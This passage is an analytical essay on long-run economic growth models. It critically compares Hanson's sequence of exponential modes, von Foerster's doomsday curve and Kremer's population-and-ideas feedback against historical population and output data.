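This is central to Ben Garfinkel's case against a steady acceleration before industry. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he looked for evidence that growth had risen with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, B came out between about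 −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes constant growth but also a good deal of acceleration. He puts little weight on this result because he doesn't trust the data. He concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off change at that time fits the evidence at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepted that the population figures between the years 1 and 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but pointed out that bad data can still rule some things out. If the world grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over those 10,000 years. Nobody is that uncertain about 10,000 BCE. If the world only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which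 Christiano found far more plausible. The usual population figures give about 43-fold growth for that period.

Losing the early figures leaves the question more open, but doesn't favour sudden jumps. Both sides have to rely more on figures for the centuries after 1500 and on their prior views about how growth works. Even these later figures are uncertain. Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

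### What radiocarbon dates can add

Counts of radiocarbon dates from organic remains, such as charcoal from hearths, offer archaeological evidence that doesn't depend on McEvedy and Jones. Garfinkel's essay gathers studies that use these counts to track population in separate regions. Many show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming in that region. To Roodman, this suggests that the agricultural revolution was several accelerations in different places.

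Christiano was less convinced, because the events that supposedly set off the bursts differ from region to region, and many of the regions already had some farming. He suspected that researchers had dated the start of "intensive" farming by looking for the point where the counts began to rise. Garfinkel said he didn't know whether they had. Random growth can also appear to contain a sudden break if researchers are free to choose where to place it.

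Newberry notes that some kinds of remains disappear over time, so counts of remains make early populations look smaller than they were and growth look faster. Christiano's main worry was that people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. If farmers left more datable material per person than foragers did, the arrival of farming would look like a population boom even if the population hadn't changed. But Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, thinks careful analysis can produce reliable population histories. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for telling a steady acceleration from a sudden change.

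Bettinger was commenting on the foragers that Zahid and colleagues studied in Wyoming and Colorado. These foragers' population grew about 0.04% a year, almost the same as the world average between 10,000 BCE and 1750 in De Long's table. Newberry gives zero as the typical growth rate for foragers. Both figures could be right if forager populations often grew for a few thousand years in one region while collapsing in another.

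Genetic data can mislead about total population, because geneticists estimate effective population size, which can move in the opposite direction to the number of people alive. If one tribe with better farming wipes out another and takes its land, the total may rise while genetic diversity, and with it the effective population, falls. This makes it harder to infer a sharp break from a 2011 study, cited by Newberry, which found population growing five times as fast with farming as in earlier expansions of foragers. After a commenter on his essay explained the problem, Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data probably couldn't show how total population had grown.

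Radiocarbon evidence is still the best check on the population guesses, and most of it covers single regions. A smooth world curve is therefore hard to interpret, even where its totals are right. If farming set off a short burst of growth in each region at a different date, world population growth could have sped up gradually over thousands of years even though it did not do so in any one region.

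## History as a few exponential growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* expressed growth modes as equations and fitted them to two million years of data. Earlier authors had drawn exponential curves beside charts of world population, but Roodman, in an essay for Open Philanthropy, credits this paper with the first look at economic output over so long a period. The detailed results here come from Hanson's May 2000 version. His December 2000 abstract gives a similar picture in round numbers, with three modes that each multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before.

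### From four exponentials to three modes

The data are 54 estimates of world product, most of them De Long's, expressed as the number of people the output could support at subsistence. Hanson fitted curves to them by minimizing squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a miss by a factor of two counts as much in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century.

He began with a simple sum of exponentials. Each term has its own starting size and constant growth rate, so the fastest-growing terms are too small to notice until late. Four terms gave a good fit. The hunting term doubles every 230,000 years. The farming term doubles every 860 years and becomes the largest around 4700 BCE. A third term doubles every 58 years and becomes the largest in 1730, and the industry term doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903.

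The 58-year term doesn't correspond to anything in particular. With only three terms the fit was visibly much worse, but the extra term seemed only to soften the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt. Hanson then joined the modes with the substitution formula instead, fitting a separate power, a, for each transition, and found that three modes were enough.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Increase in world product due to the mode | Substitution power (a) with what came before |
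| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE, where the data start | 8.9 doublings (about 480-fold) | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 doublings (about 190-fold) | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 doublings (about 590-fold) | 0.094 |

The three-mode curve's average error was 1.7%, against 1.8% for the four-term sum and 10% for the best single hyperbola. These are presumably errors in the logarithm of output. They would be implausibly small for output itself, since De Long's estimate of world output rises by about 40% between 1300 and 1400 while the three-mode curve rises by 9%, so the curve must be off by more than 10% in at least one of those years. Hanson attributed most of the remaining error to swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

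The comparison with the hyperbola is also a little unfair, because the hyperbola has only three adjustable numbers. The four-term sum has eight, a starting size and a growth rate for each mode. The three-mode version also has eight, counting its two substitution powers. Some of the hyperbola's larger error must come from having fewer adjustable numbers.

### How long each takeover lasts

When a new mode goes from 10% to 90% of total earnings, the ratio of its earnings to everyone else's goes from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise. By the share law this takes

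years = ln 81 / (a × (g_new − g_old))

With Hanson's values, farming takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% (roughly 6060 to 3650 BCE), and industry takes about 430 (roughly 1806 to 2234). The industrial takeover is shorter in years but far more gradual when measured in doublings, since industry doubles nearly seventy times over that range, compared with fewer than three times for farming.

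The same values give a growth rate for every year.

| Year | Industry's share of earnings | Growth of world product | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% a year | 62 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.5% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 2020 | 50% | 5.5% | 13 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 7.7% | 9 years |

Hanson calls industry a complement to farming because he draws the line between substitutes and complements at a = 1. Economists usually draw it at a = 0, where the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − a), equals 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which relative quantities change when relative prices change by 1%, and economists call two things substitutes when it is above 1. For industry and farming it is 1.10, so in standard usage industry is a weak substitute for farming.

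The farming value of 2.4 is also odd, because it lies outside the range that economists normally allow. It means that two modes of equal size together produce only about 1.33 times what one would produce alone, instead of twice as much. Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, which would have that effect.

At a = 0.094, by contrast, two equal modes together produce about 1,600 times as much as either would alone. The size of industry in the formula therefore can't be a countable amount of goods. This multiplying effect is how, by 2000, industry could have made world product 590 times what farming and hunting would have produced without it, while still earning less than half of world income.

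### An industrial revolution that arrives in 2020

Hanson (2000) announced a revision of the paper to a mailing list in March 2000, in a post titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. The cryptographer Hal Finney (2000) replied the next day with praise and a list of doubts. The revision dated industry's takeover from farming to 2019, which Finney at first took for a typo. He asked whether farming could still be producing more than industry when farmers were only a tiny percentage of the American population.

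Hanson called these good questions and said he would try to look into them. In the May version, he answers that one shouldn't take the names of the modes too literally, and that much of the non-farming economy must count as part of the old mode. This lets him keep the date, but if the old mode includes an unspecified part of the world's factories and offices, nobody can compare the model's 45% share for industry in 2000 with any statistics.

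The late date may be due to industry reaching different countries at different times. Britain industrialised long before China, so the world total changed more slowly than any one country's, and a formula with a single world transition can only represent this as a very gradual transition. But staggered arrival doesn't explain why industry should double every 6.3 years, which is growth of 11% a year. No country at the technological frontier has sustained a rate near that, though fast-growing latecomers have come close for a few decades while catching up.

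Finney also doubted the doubling time of 6.3 years and thought the model's alternative figures of 15 or 58 years more reasonable. Hanson replied that in the middle of a transition the growth rate is only half what it will be at the end, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century was consistent with the model. In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he still maintained that the transition wasn't over and that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

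If so, growth should have sped up after 2000. The May values imply that world product would multiply by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but according to Roodman it doubled. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Hanson fitted the model to a series that includes De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Without that allowance, the model's figure would be about 2.4, still too high. Nineteen years that include a global financial crisis aren't enough to tell whether the prediction is right, but so far there is no sign of growth approaching a six-year doubling time.

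### What a mode is supposed to be

Hanson takes the good fit as a sign that only a few changes in economic history were fundamental. If the industrial mode was already growing at close to its eventual rate while it was still a small part of the economy, we should be able to identify it by looking for things that were doubling every 6 to 15 years before it became dominant.

Hanson's best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years in the century before 1750 and has doubled about every 15 years since. The number of important discoveries has doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson suggests that the older modes spread seeds and artefacts from place to place, whereas industry depended on networks of specialists who passed on knowledge within their own subject.

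The numbers hardly test this appealing idea. Narrow measures of science grow more slowly than broad ones, so some measure will match almost any doubling time that the fit produces. Hanson matches published papers to the 15 years of the four-term sum, and "a very broad measure" of scientific activity to the 6.3 years of the three-mode version. The growth of journals also doesn't quite fit a mode, since its rate doubled around 1750 and a mode's rate should be constant.

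In the model as Roodman describes it, the growth processes behind every mode, including farming and industry, were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different amounts of time to reach a measurable size. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the farming term of the four-term sum, run backwards from 4700 BCE, is less than the output of a single person before about 23,000 BCE.

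Hanson discusses two possible explanations for how each mode begins. A faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or people may discover new modes by chance, and a larger economy allows more attempts. Either idea would explain why nobody started farming half a million years earlier. But the equations he fitted include neither idea, so the fit doesn't directly support them. The ideas also don't specify what size or technology the next mode would require.

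### How many modes there were

Hanson judged the number of modes largely by eye. He calls both his fits "eyeball-pleasing", and he didn't apply a formal penalty for adding terms.

The number of modes also changed with the data. The table that Finney quoted from the March version has four modes joined by substitution powers, including two before farming that double every 1.37 million and every 130,000 years. In April, after Hanson had replaced De Long's oldest population figures, a single hunting mode was enough. The doubling times for farming and industry barely changed, from 908 and 6.3 years in March to 909 and 6.3 in May. The division between foragers and farmers therefore looks fairly robust to this change, but the claim that foragers grew at one steady rate for two million years does not, because it depends on the few prehistoric estimates that Hanson chose.

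Even with good data, choosing a different type of curve can produce different phases. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth gradually falls. In his estimates for the distant past, the yearly increase gets larger in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Dividing history this way adds a break around 1930 that Hanson's three-mode version lacks, and leaves no period of constant exponential growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon have since tested this additive model against the usual exponential one and also favour the additive model. These papers don't refute Hanson's fit, because they concern productivity, and world output also depends on population and capital. But they give reason to question the assumption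 that percentage growth is constant within a mode.

Hanson adds one earlier mode for comparison, the growth of animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Since he measures relative brain size against body size raised to the power 2/3, the two rates combine as

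1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

so the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. Hunting, which doubles every 224,000 years, is then about 150 times as fast. That is close to the later speed-ups of about 250 times from hunting to farming and 140 from farming to industry. Hanson's reason for including brains is that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

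The similarity is striking, but it is weak evidence. Hanson acknowledges that brain size isn't output, and nothing connects the two series except that one follows the other. Other measures of progress before humans, such as the number of species or the total mass of living things, would probably have given a different ratio. Brain size also doesn't fit the other regularity, that each mode multiplies its quantity by a few hundred. The size of the largest brain doubled about 16 times, a 65,000-fold increase.

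### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and how much the economy grows before it arrives. Each past transition gives one possible value for each. The table shows what the next mode's doubling time would be if each past speed-up were repeated.

| Speed-up that repeats | Four-term sum | Three joined modes |
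| --- | --- | --- |
| Brains to hunting | 0.1 years | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 0.05 years | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to the 58-year term | 1 year | – |
| The 58-year term to industry | 4 years | – |
| Farming to industry | – | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson prefers the three-mode version and calls its result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". That precision is deceptive, because the two models fit history almost equally well, yet the next doubling time could be anywhere from nine days to four years depending on which one we use. The three-mode forecast also starts from a fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached. If we start instead from the recent doubling time of 15 years, industry grows only about 60 times as fast as farming did, and another 60-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of three months.

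The timing of the next mode is even harder to estimate. In the three-mode version, if industry had lasted for as many doublings of world product as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson wrote, so he instead counted doublings of the industrial mode alone, starting from the year it becomes the largest part of the total. This gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. The four-term sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 using brain growth. Changing the measure after the first one fails is understandable in exploratory work, but it makes "within the next century" sound better founded than it is.

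The claim also changed from version to version. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected the next mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By April 2000, he was calling a doubling time of weeks a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the May version, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that the world "will likely see" such a change. In the later version that Cold Takes quotes, he wrote only that the world "could see" one. In the December abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The forecast growth became faster as Hanson became more cautious about it, although no new transition had occurred in the meantime.

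In Hanson's illustration of a mode with a doubling time of weeks, people first notice the new mode in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A much slower mode would still be over quickly. If the economy doubled every two years, twenty doublings would take forty years and make it a million times larger, and no mode of economic growth so far has lasted that many doublings. Hanson expects growth to run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

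Roodman points out that continuing the pattern through further modes would lead to a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. If every mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, then industry lasts 50 years, the next mode four months, and the one after that less than a day. Infinitely many modes, starting with industry, would fit into less than 51 years. Anyone who accepts the forecast for the next mode therefore needs a reason why the series stops. Hanson's reason is physical limits.

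### Testing the model on the past

Hanson checked the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth from 1900 to 2000. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase, about 5% below the actual 37-fold increase in his series. The three-mode version predicted a 22-fold increase because it dated the arrival of industry to about 2060 instead of 2020, but its doubling time for industry was almost the same, 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates.

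The four-term result is impressive for a century that included two world wars and a depression, but a little less so because De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods since 1800 contributes about a factor of two to the 37. The nineteenth-century data that Hanson fitted also included this allowance, so the models only had to continue it.

The version he prefers did worse, and its error also affects the forecast. If industry arrived in 2060, the forecast dates for the next mode would move from 2067 and 2075 to about 2107 and 2115.

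More importantly, the industrial transition was well under way by 1900. Extending it for another century is a different task from predicting a mode that nobody has seen yet, which the forecast for the present century requires. We can roughly test the method on that task by imagining a forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's fitted values for hunting and farming but nothing about industry. If the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting (8.9, rather than the actual 7.6), they would have expected it to remain the largest part of the economy until about the year 3200. If they had assumed that the speed-up from hunting to farming would repeat, they would have expected the next mode to double every 3.8 years. They would have been right to expect a mode enormously faster than farming, but wrong about the date by more than a thousand years.

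Two transitions between economic modes are too few to show how typical either was. A third could easily be ten times faster or slower than both, or the series may have ended. The same limitation applies to the paper's more general lesson that modes speed up growth by similar amounts. Cold Takes, which is sympathetic to the paper, treats the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if the modes do follow a regular pattern.

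In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the next mode to take over within about five years and then double the economy every month or faster. Nobody can check that yet, so he looks for another test in what the model implies about foragers. If their era was a single mode, human abilities should have grown fairly smoothly, without the sudden revolution in behaviour that many archaeologists used to place around 50,000 years ago. He cites reports that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many artefacts typical of much later sites.

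These finds count against a sudden revolution, but the post also says that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. One of the paper's main results was that its model has a sharp transition to farming. In the model, with a = 2.4, farming contributes less than a thousandth of total growth in 12,000 BCE and doesn't double the foragers' growth rate until about 7900 BCE. An acceleration spread over 95,000 years would need a much lower value of a, or another mode in between. It is also what one would expect if growth never had separate modes and simply sped up as the population grew.

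## The feedback between population and ideas

The main alternative to explaining growth as a series of modes is that a single process has been at work throughout history. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and the extra people have more ideas in turn. If this feedback loop explains the record, growth could have sped up for ten thousand years without any new process taking over. Farming and industry would be two of the loop's larger products.

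### A curve that ran to infinity

In *Doomsday* (1960), the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with biologists' usual account of crowding. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly does worse as their number rises, and the population levels off. The engineers thought people might be different, because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, a whole population would act as one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition would play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and used the data to estimate how steeply.

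They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The scale exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%, and the authors put the error on the doomsday date at five and a half years. That date, 13 November, was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

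The table compares the curve with the population figures Kremer used and, for the last two rows, with UN figures.

| Year | Population on the curve | Estimated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |
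| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion |

For three decades the forecast did better than its critics expected. They had called the work "ridiculous" in letters to *Science*, but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population stayed above the forecast curve until around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still above the curve in 1994, a difference too small to matter given the errors in any world count. For July 2026, the UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8.3 billion people, while the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped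 holding.

The curve fits the distant past less well. For the year 1, it gives a population little more than half the usual modern estimate, so the 7% error depends on which estimates one includes. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the economist Javier Birchenall, whose new essay in *Science* is described in *Nautilus*, points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

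### Kremer's model, line by line

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two older ideas into a mechanism, which the metaphor of coalitions against nature largely lacks. Malthus held that the level of technology limits the size of the population, and the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

The model starts with output:

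Y = A × P^(1−λ) × T^λ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is the number of people and T is the amount of land. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. Doubling both people and land doubles output, but doubling people alone adds less than that, because they have to share the land. Since the amount of land doesn't change, Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by P then gives income per person:

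Y/P = A / P^λ

Next comes the Malthusian assumption. When income is above subsistence, population grows until crowding brings income back down, and when it is below, population shrinks. If this happens quickly, income stays at some subsistence level m, and the equation gives the number of people that a level of technology can support:

P = (A/m)^(1/λ)

Kremer calls one-third a generous value for λ. With that value, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement supports 33% more people. For small changes, this means

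growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / λ

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea however many others there are, and each idea improves technology by a certain percentage. If q measures how inventive the average person is, then

growth rate of A = q × P

Substituting this into the previous line gives

growth rate of P = (q/λ) × P

This is the equation for growth that rises with size, with B equal to 1. Kremer derives von Foerster's curve from assumptions about land, births and inventors.

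The value of 1 depends on the assumption that every idea improves technology by a percentage. Suppose instead that the yearly addition to technology is q × P^n × A^f, a more general form that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones. The exponent n allows for inventors helping or duplicating each other, and f for how far existing technology makes the next idea easier or harder. The same steps then give

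B = n − λ × (1 − f)

If ideas don't build on each other at all (f = 0) and invention is proportional to population (n = 1), B is still about two-thirds. With n = 1 and λ at one-third, B stays above zero for any f above −2. At f = −2, doubling technology would cut the amount each person adds to it per year by three-quarters. So the loop can produce faster-than-exponential growth even when new ideas become much harder to find, as long as population keeps responding to technology.

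### Why an idea differs from a plough

Economists call ideas nonrival because everyone can use them at once. When one farmer is using a plough, a neighbour can't use it, but any number of farmers can know how to make one. The cost of an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it.

The model needs inventions that everyone can use at once. Suppose a million people produce one useful invention a year, and two million produce two. If everyone can use both inventions, technology improves twice as fast for the larger population. If each invention could serve only a million people, the larger population would have to divide its two inventions between two groups. Each person would still get only one new invention a year, so the growth rate wouldn't rise with population.

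Nonrivalry also explains why one can't test the theory by checking whether more populous countries are richer. If ideas travel, even slowly, the population that matters for a country is everyone whose ideas can reach it. Kremer contrasts Belgium with Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium had fewer people, but it could use technology from all over the world, and it had the schooling and institutions to do so.

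### How well growth followed population

Kremer compared world population at 37 dates, from 1 million BCE to 1980, with average growth from each date to the next. Each additional billion people was associated with another 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated B instead of assuming it was 1, he got 1.03 for the whole sample and 1.22 when he stopped in 1960, before population growth began to level off. Those estimates give longer intervals more weight because random shocks partly cancel out over time. Without the weights, the estimates are 1.43 and 0.91.

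All four values are well above zero, but the fit is worse than 92% suggests, because growth before modern times was so slow that even a large proportional error has little effect on a regression of this kind. The third column of the next table applies Kremer's 0.524 points per billion to the population at each date.

| Date | Population | Growth the rule gives | Recorded growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
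| 300,000 BCE | 1 million | 0.0005% a year | 0.0004% a year |
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | 0.8% |

The rule fits recorded growth well from 1500 to 1900. But recorded growth in 5000 BCE was about 13 times the rate the rule gives, and between 1000 BCE and the year 1 growth fell by more than half while population more than tripled. Kremer noticed signs of unusually high growth before 200 BCE and suggested that people were still settling new land. That is plausible, but it adds a second process, and the account is appealing because it needs only one.

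A cruder calculation gives equal weight to errors of the same proportion. Between 5000 BCE and 1960, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate about 60-fold, which implies a B of 0.64. Starting from 10,000 BCE gives 0.92. On the usual figures, the growth rate clearly rose with population over the long run, but the evidence that it rose in exact proportion comes mostly from the last five centuries.

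Kremer argued that random errors in the data should hide the relationship between population size and growth rate. If the estimate for some date is too low, later growth looks too high, so small populations seem to grow faster than they did. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones had no theory like his in mind when they compiled their atlas. Both points are fair, but they don't help much if the figure for the year 1 is badly wrong.

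Roodman criticises the statistics for a different reason. Kremer uses the same equation for intervals of ten years and of thousands of years, but a plague early in a long interval changes how fast population grows for the rest of it. Roodman's method allows for shocks at every moment. The length of the interval affects the result. On 11 nearly evenly spaced dates, mostly 200 years apart, the effect of a billion people doubles to 1.11 points. Kremer had expected a rise, since population grows during an interval.

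Output can have a different scale exponent from population. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev lets income rise above subsistence and finds that the surplus per person should grow in proportion to population. Total surplus then grows with the square of population. If total output does too, its growth rate is twice that of population and rises with the square root of output, so B for output is 0.5. That is close to Roodman's 0.55 for world output, which makes the gap between his estimate and Kremer's less puzzling. Korotayev fitted a curve of this kind to world output from the year 1 to 1973, and the curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005.

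### Five lands that lost contact

World totals give only one history to fit, so Kremer compared regions that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between some inhabited regions. From then until about 1500, people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island (a small island near Tasmania) had almost no contact with one another. If all five regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

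The ranking matched what the model predicts. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Kremer also calculated the population densities that the model implies. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the value of q/λ that gives the correct density for the Old World, so only the other regions' densities test the model.

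| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that the populations of Australia and Tasmania barely changed over 11,500 years while the Old World's grew substantially. But it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population of 14 million, which is at the low end of the estimates, so a higher figure would widen the gap. When Kremer started with a larger world population and treated sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rose to about 0.2. The calculation also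 requires each additional billion people to raise growth by 3.35 percentage points, over six times as much as in the main regression. Kremer attributes part of this difference to the regression's assumption that technology could spread between regions.

If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four surviving societies would have had a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of falling in the predicted order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. A single swapped pair would have broken the match. Flinders Island is weaker evidence than the 1 in 120 figure would imply, because at the model's starting density it would have had about 21 inhabitants, and a group that small can die out through bad luck in births or one lost boat, however inventive its members are.

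A larger land mass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to try them in, so its people could have advanced faster even if each extra person contributed nothing. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from the effect of land.

In the simple model technology never declines, but archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. If skills disappear when too few people practise them, a small population might stagnate or fall back, and the feedback would start only above some minimum population size.

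### Did more people really mean more ideas?

China and India are the obvious counterexamples, because they had huge populations and in recent centuries produced relatively little new technology. Kremer answers that poverty may make people less inventive. An unexplained rise in births crowds the land and lowers income, which could reduce invention overall. With λ at one-third, that happens only if each person's inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. Over thousands of years the problem doesn't arise in his model, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays the same.

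He makes a similar argument about institutions. Laws and governments affect how inventive people are, and between countries or over short periods they may matter more than population size. He expects these differences to average out over the long run, so long as they are independent of population. It seems doubtful to me that they were, because cities, writing and large markets all came with larger populations. If these made each person more inventive, the regression would count their effect as an effect of population. That would be partly right, since building cities required many people, but the estimate would also include the effects of institutions that arose for other reasons. When Kremer ends the data in 1960, he finds a break around 1800, and he thinks people may have become more productive at research around that time.

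Energy is a stronger rival explanation for growth after 1800 than before. Coal did work that had previously required woodland for fuel and pasture for draught animals, so it acts like extra land in the model. Population and output could then rise faster without a faster flow of ideas. But the coal had always been there, and people needed inventions such as pumps and engines to make much use of it. Fossil fuels can't explain much of any acceleration before the eighteenth century, but the population data for that period are also the least reliable.

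Kremer can rule out the simplest version of the idea that technology sped up by itself, without help from population. For technology alone to produce the historical pattern, n would have to be 0 and f about 4, and a doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase by anything close to that much. A more complicated version, in which f was high for most of history and then fell, would still fit.

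*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. This is consistent with Kremer's theory, which predicts very slow progress from a population of a few million. The steady population growth of about 0.04% a year that Zahid and colleagues found among foragers in Wyoming and Colorado is harder to reconcile with the theory. For a world population of 4 or 5 million, Kremer's rule gives less than a tenth of that rate. One fast-growing region doesn't refute a theory about the world total, but growth there doesn't appear to have depended on how many people there were to invent things.

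Historians have a more basic objection, which is that the equation treats the world's people as one population that shares its ideas, though before 1492 a Tasmanian invention couldn't reach anyone in Central Asia. Korotayev replies that most people already lived within a single network. It began between the Balkans and the Indus valley and included East Asia by the third millennium BCE, when wheat, barley, cattle and sheep arrived there. Major innovations took centuries to cross the network, but that delay matters little for a trend visible only over millennia.

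The spread of crops and animals is good evidence for contact. But Korotayev also infers the network from the accelerating population curve, which is circular if the aim is to show that shared ideas caused the curve. Kremer's separate regressions for Europe, China and India don't settle the question either. Growth rose with population in all three, but world population was also rising, so a region that imported its ideas would show the same pattern.

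### Acceleration without infinity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model contains much the same loop, but its population stays finite at every date. Roodman explains that Lee made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels, whereas in Kremer's equation growth depends on the level of population itself. Lee's population can therefore grow as a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the total grows exponentially. Growth speeds up for as long as the loop lasts.

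Two rules based on population alone can both give a growth rate of 0.1% a year at 100 million people and 1% at a billion, but different rates at 10 billion. Under Kremer's rule, a tenfold rise in population multiplies the growth rate by ten, so it reaches 10% a year at 10 billion people. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold rise adds 0.9 percentage points, so the rate reaches only 1.9%. Someone with data from only the first two populations couldn't tell which rule was right.

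The two models also differ on why people innovate. Lee follows the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have reduced the effort to invent, whereas income and technological change rose together for much of history. Lee's equations also let population growth slow as technology advances. Kremer adds this only in a fuller version of his model, where people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

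## Whether the record shows smooth acceleration or a few steps

The feedback between population and ideas implies that growth sped up gradually, whereas Hanson's modes imply long periods at a constant growth rate with jumps between them. On a chart, both look much like the estimates of world output. Choosing between them requires some idea of how far plagues, wars and luck could push an economy away from its underlying path.

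### Why a good fit can mean very little

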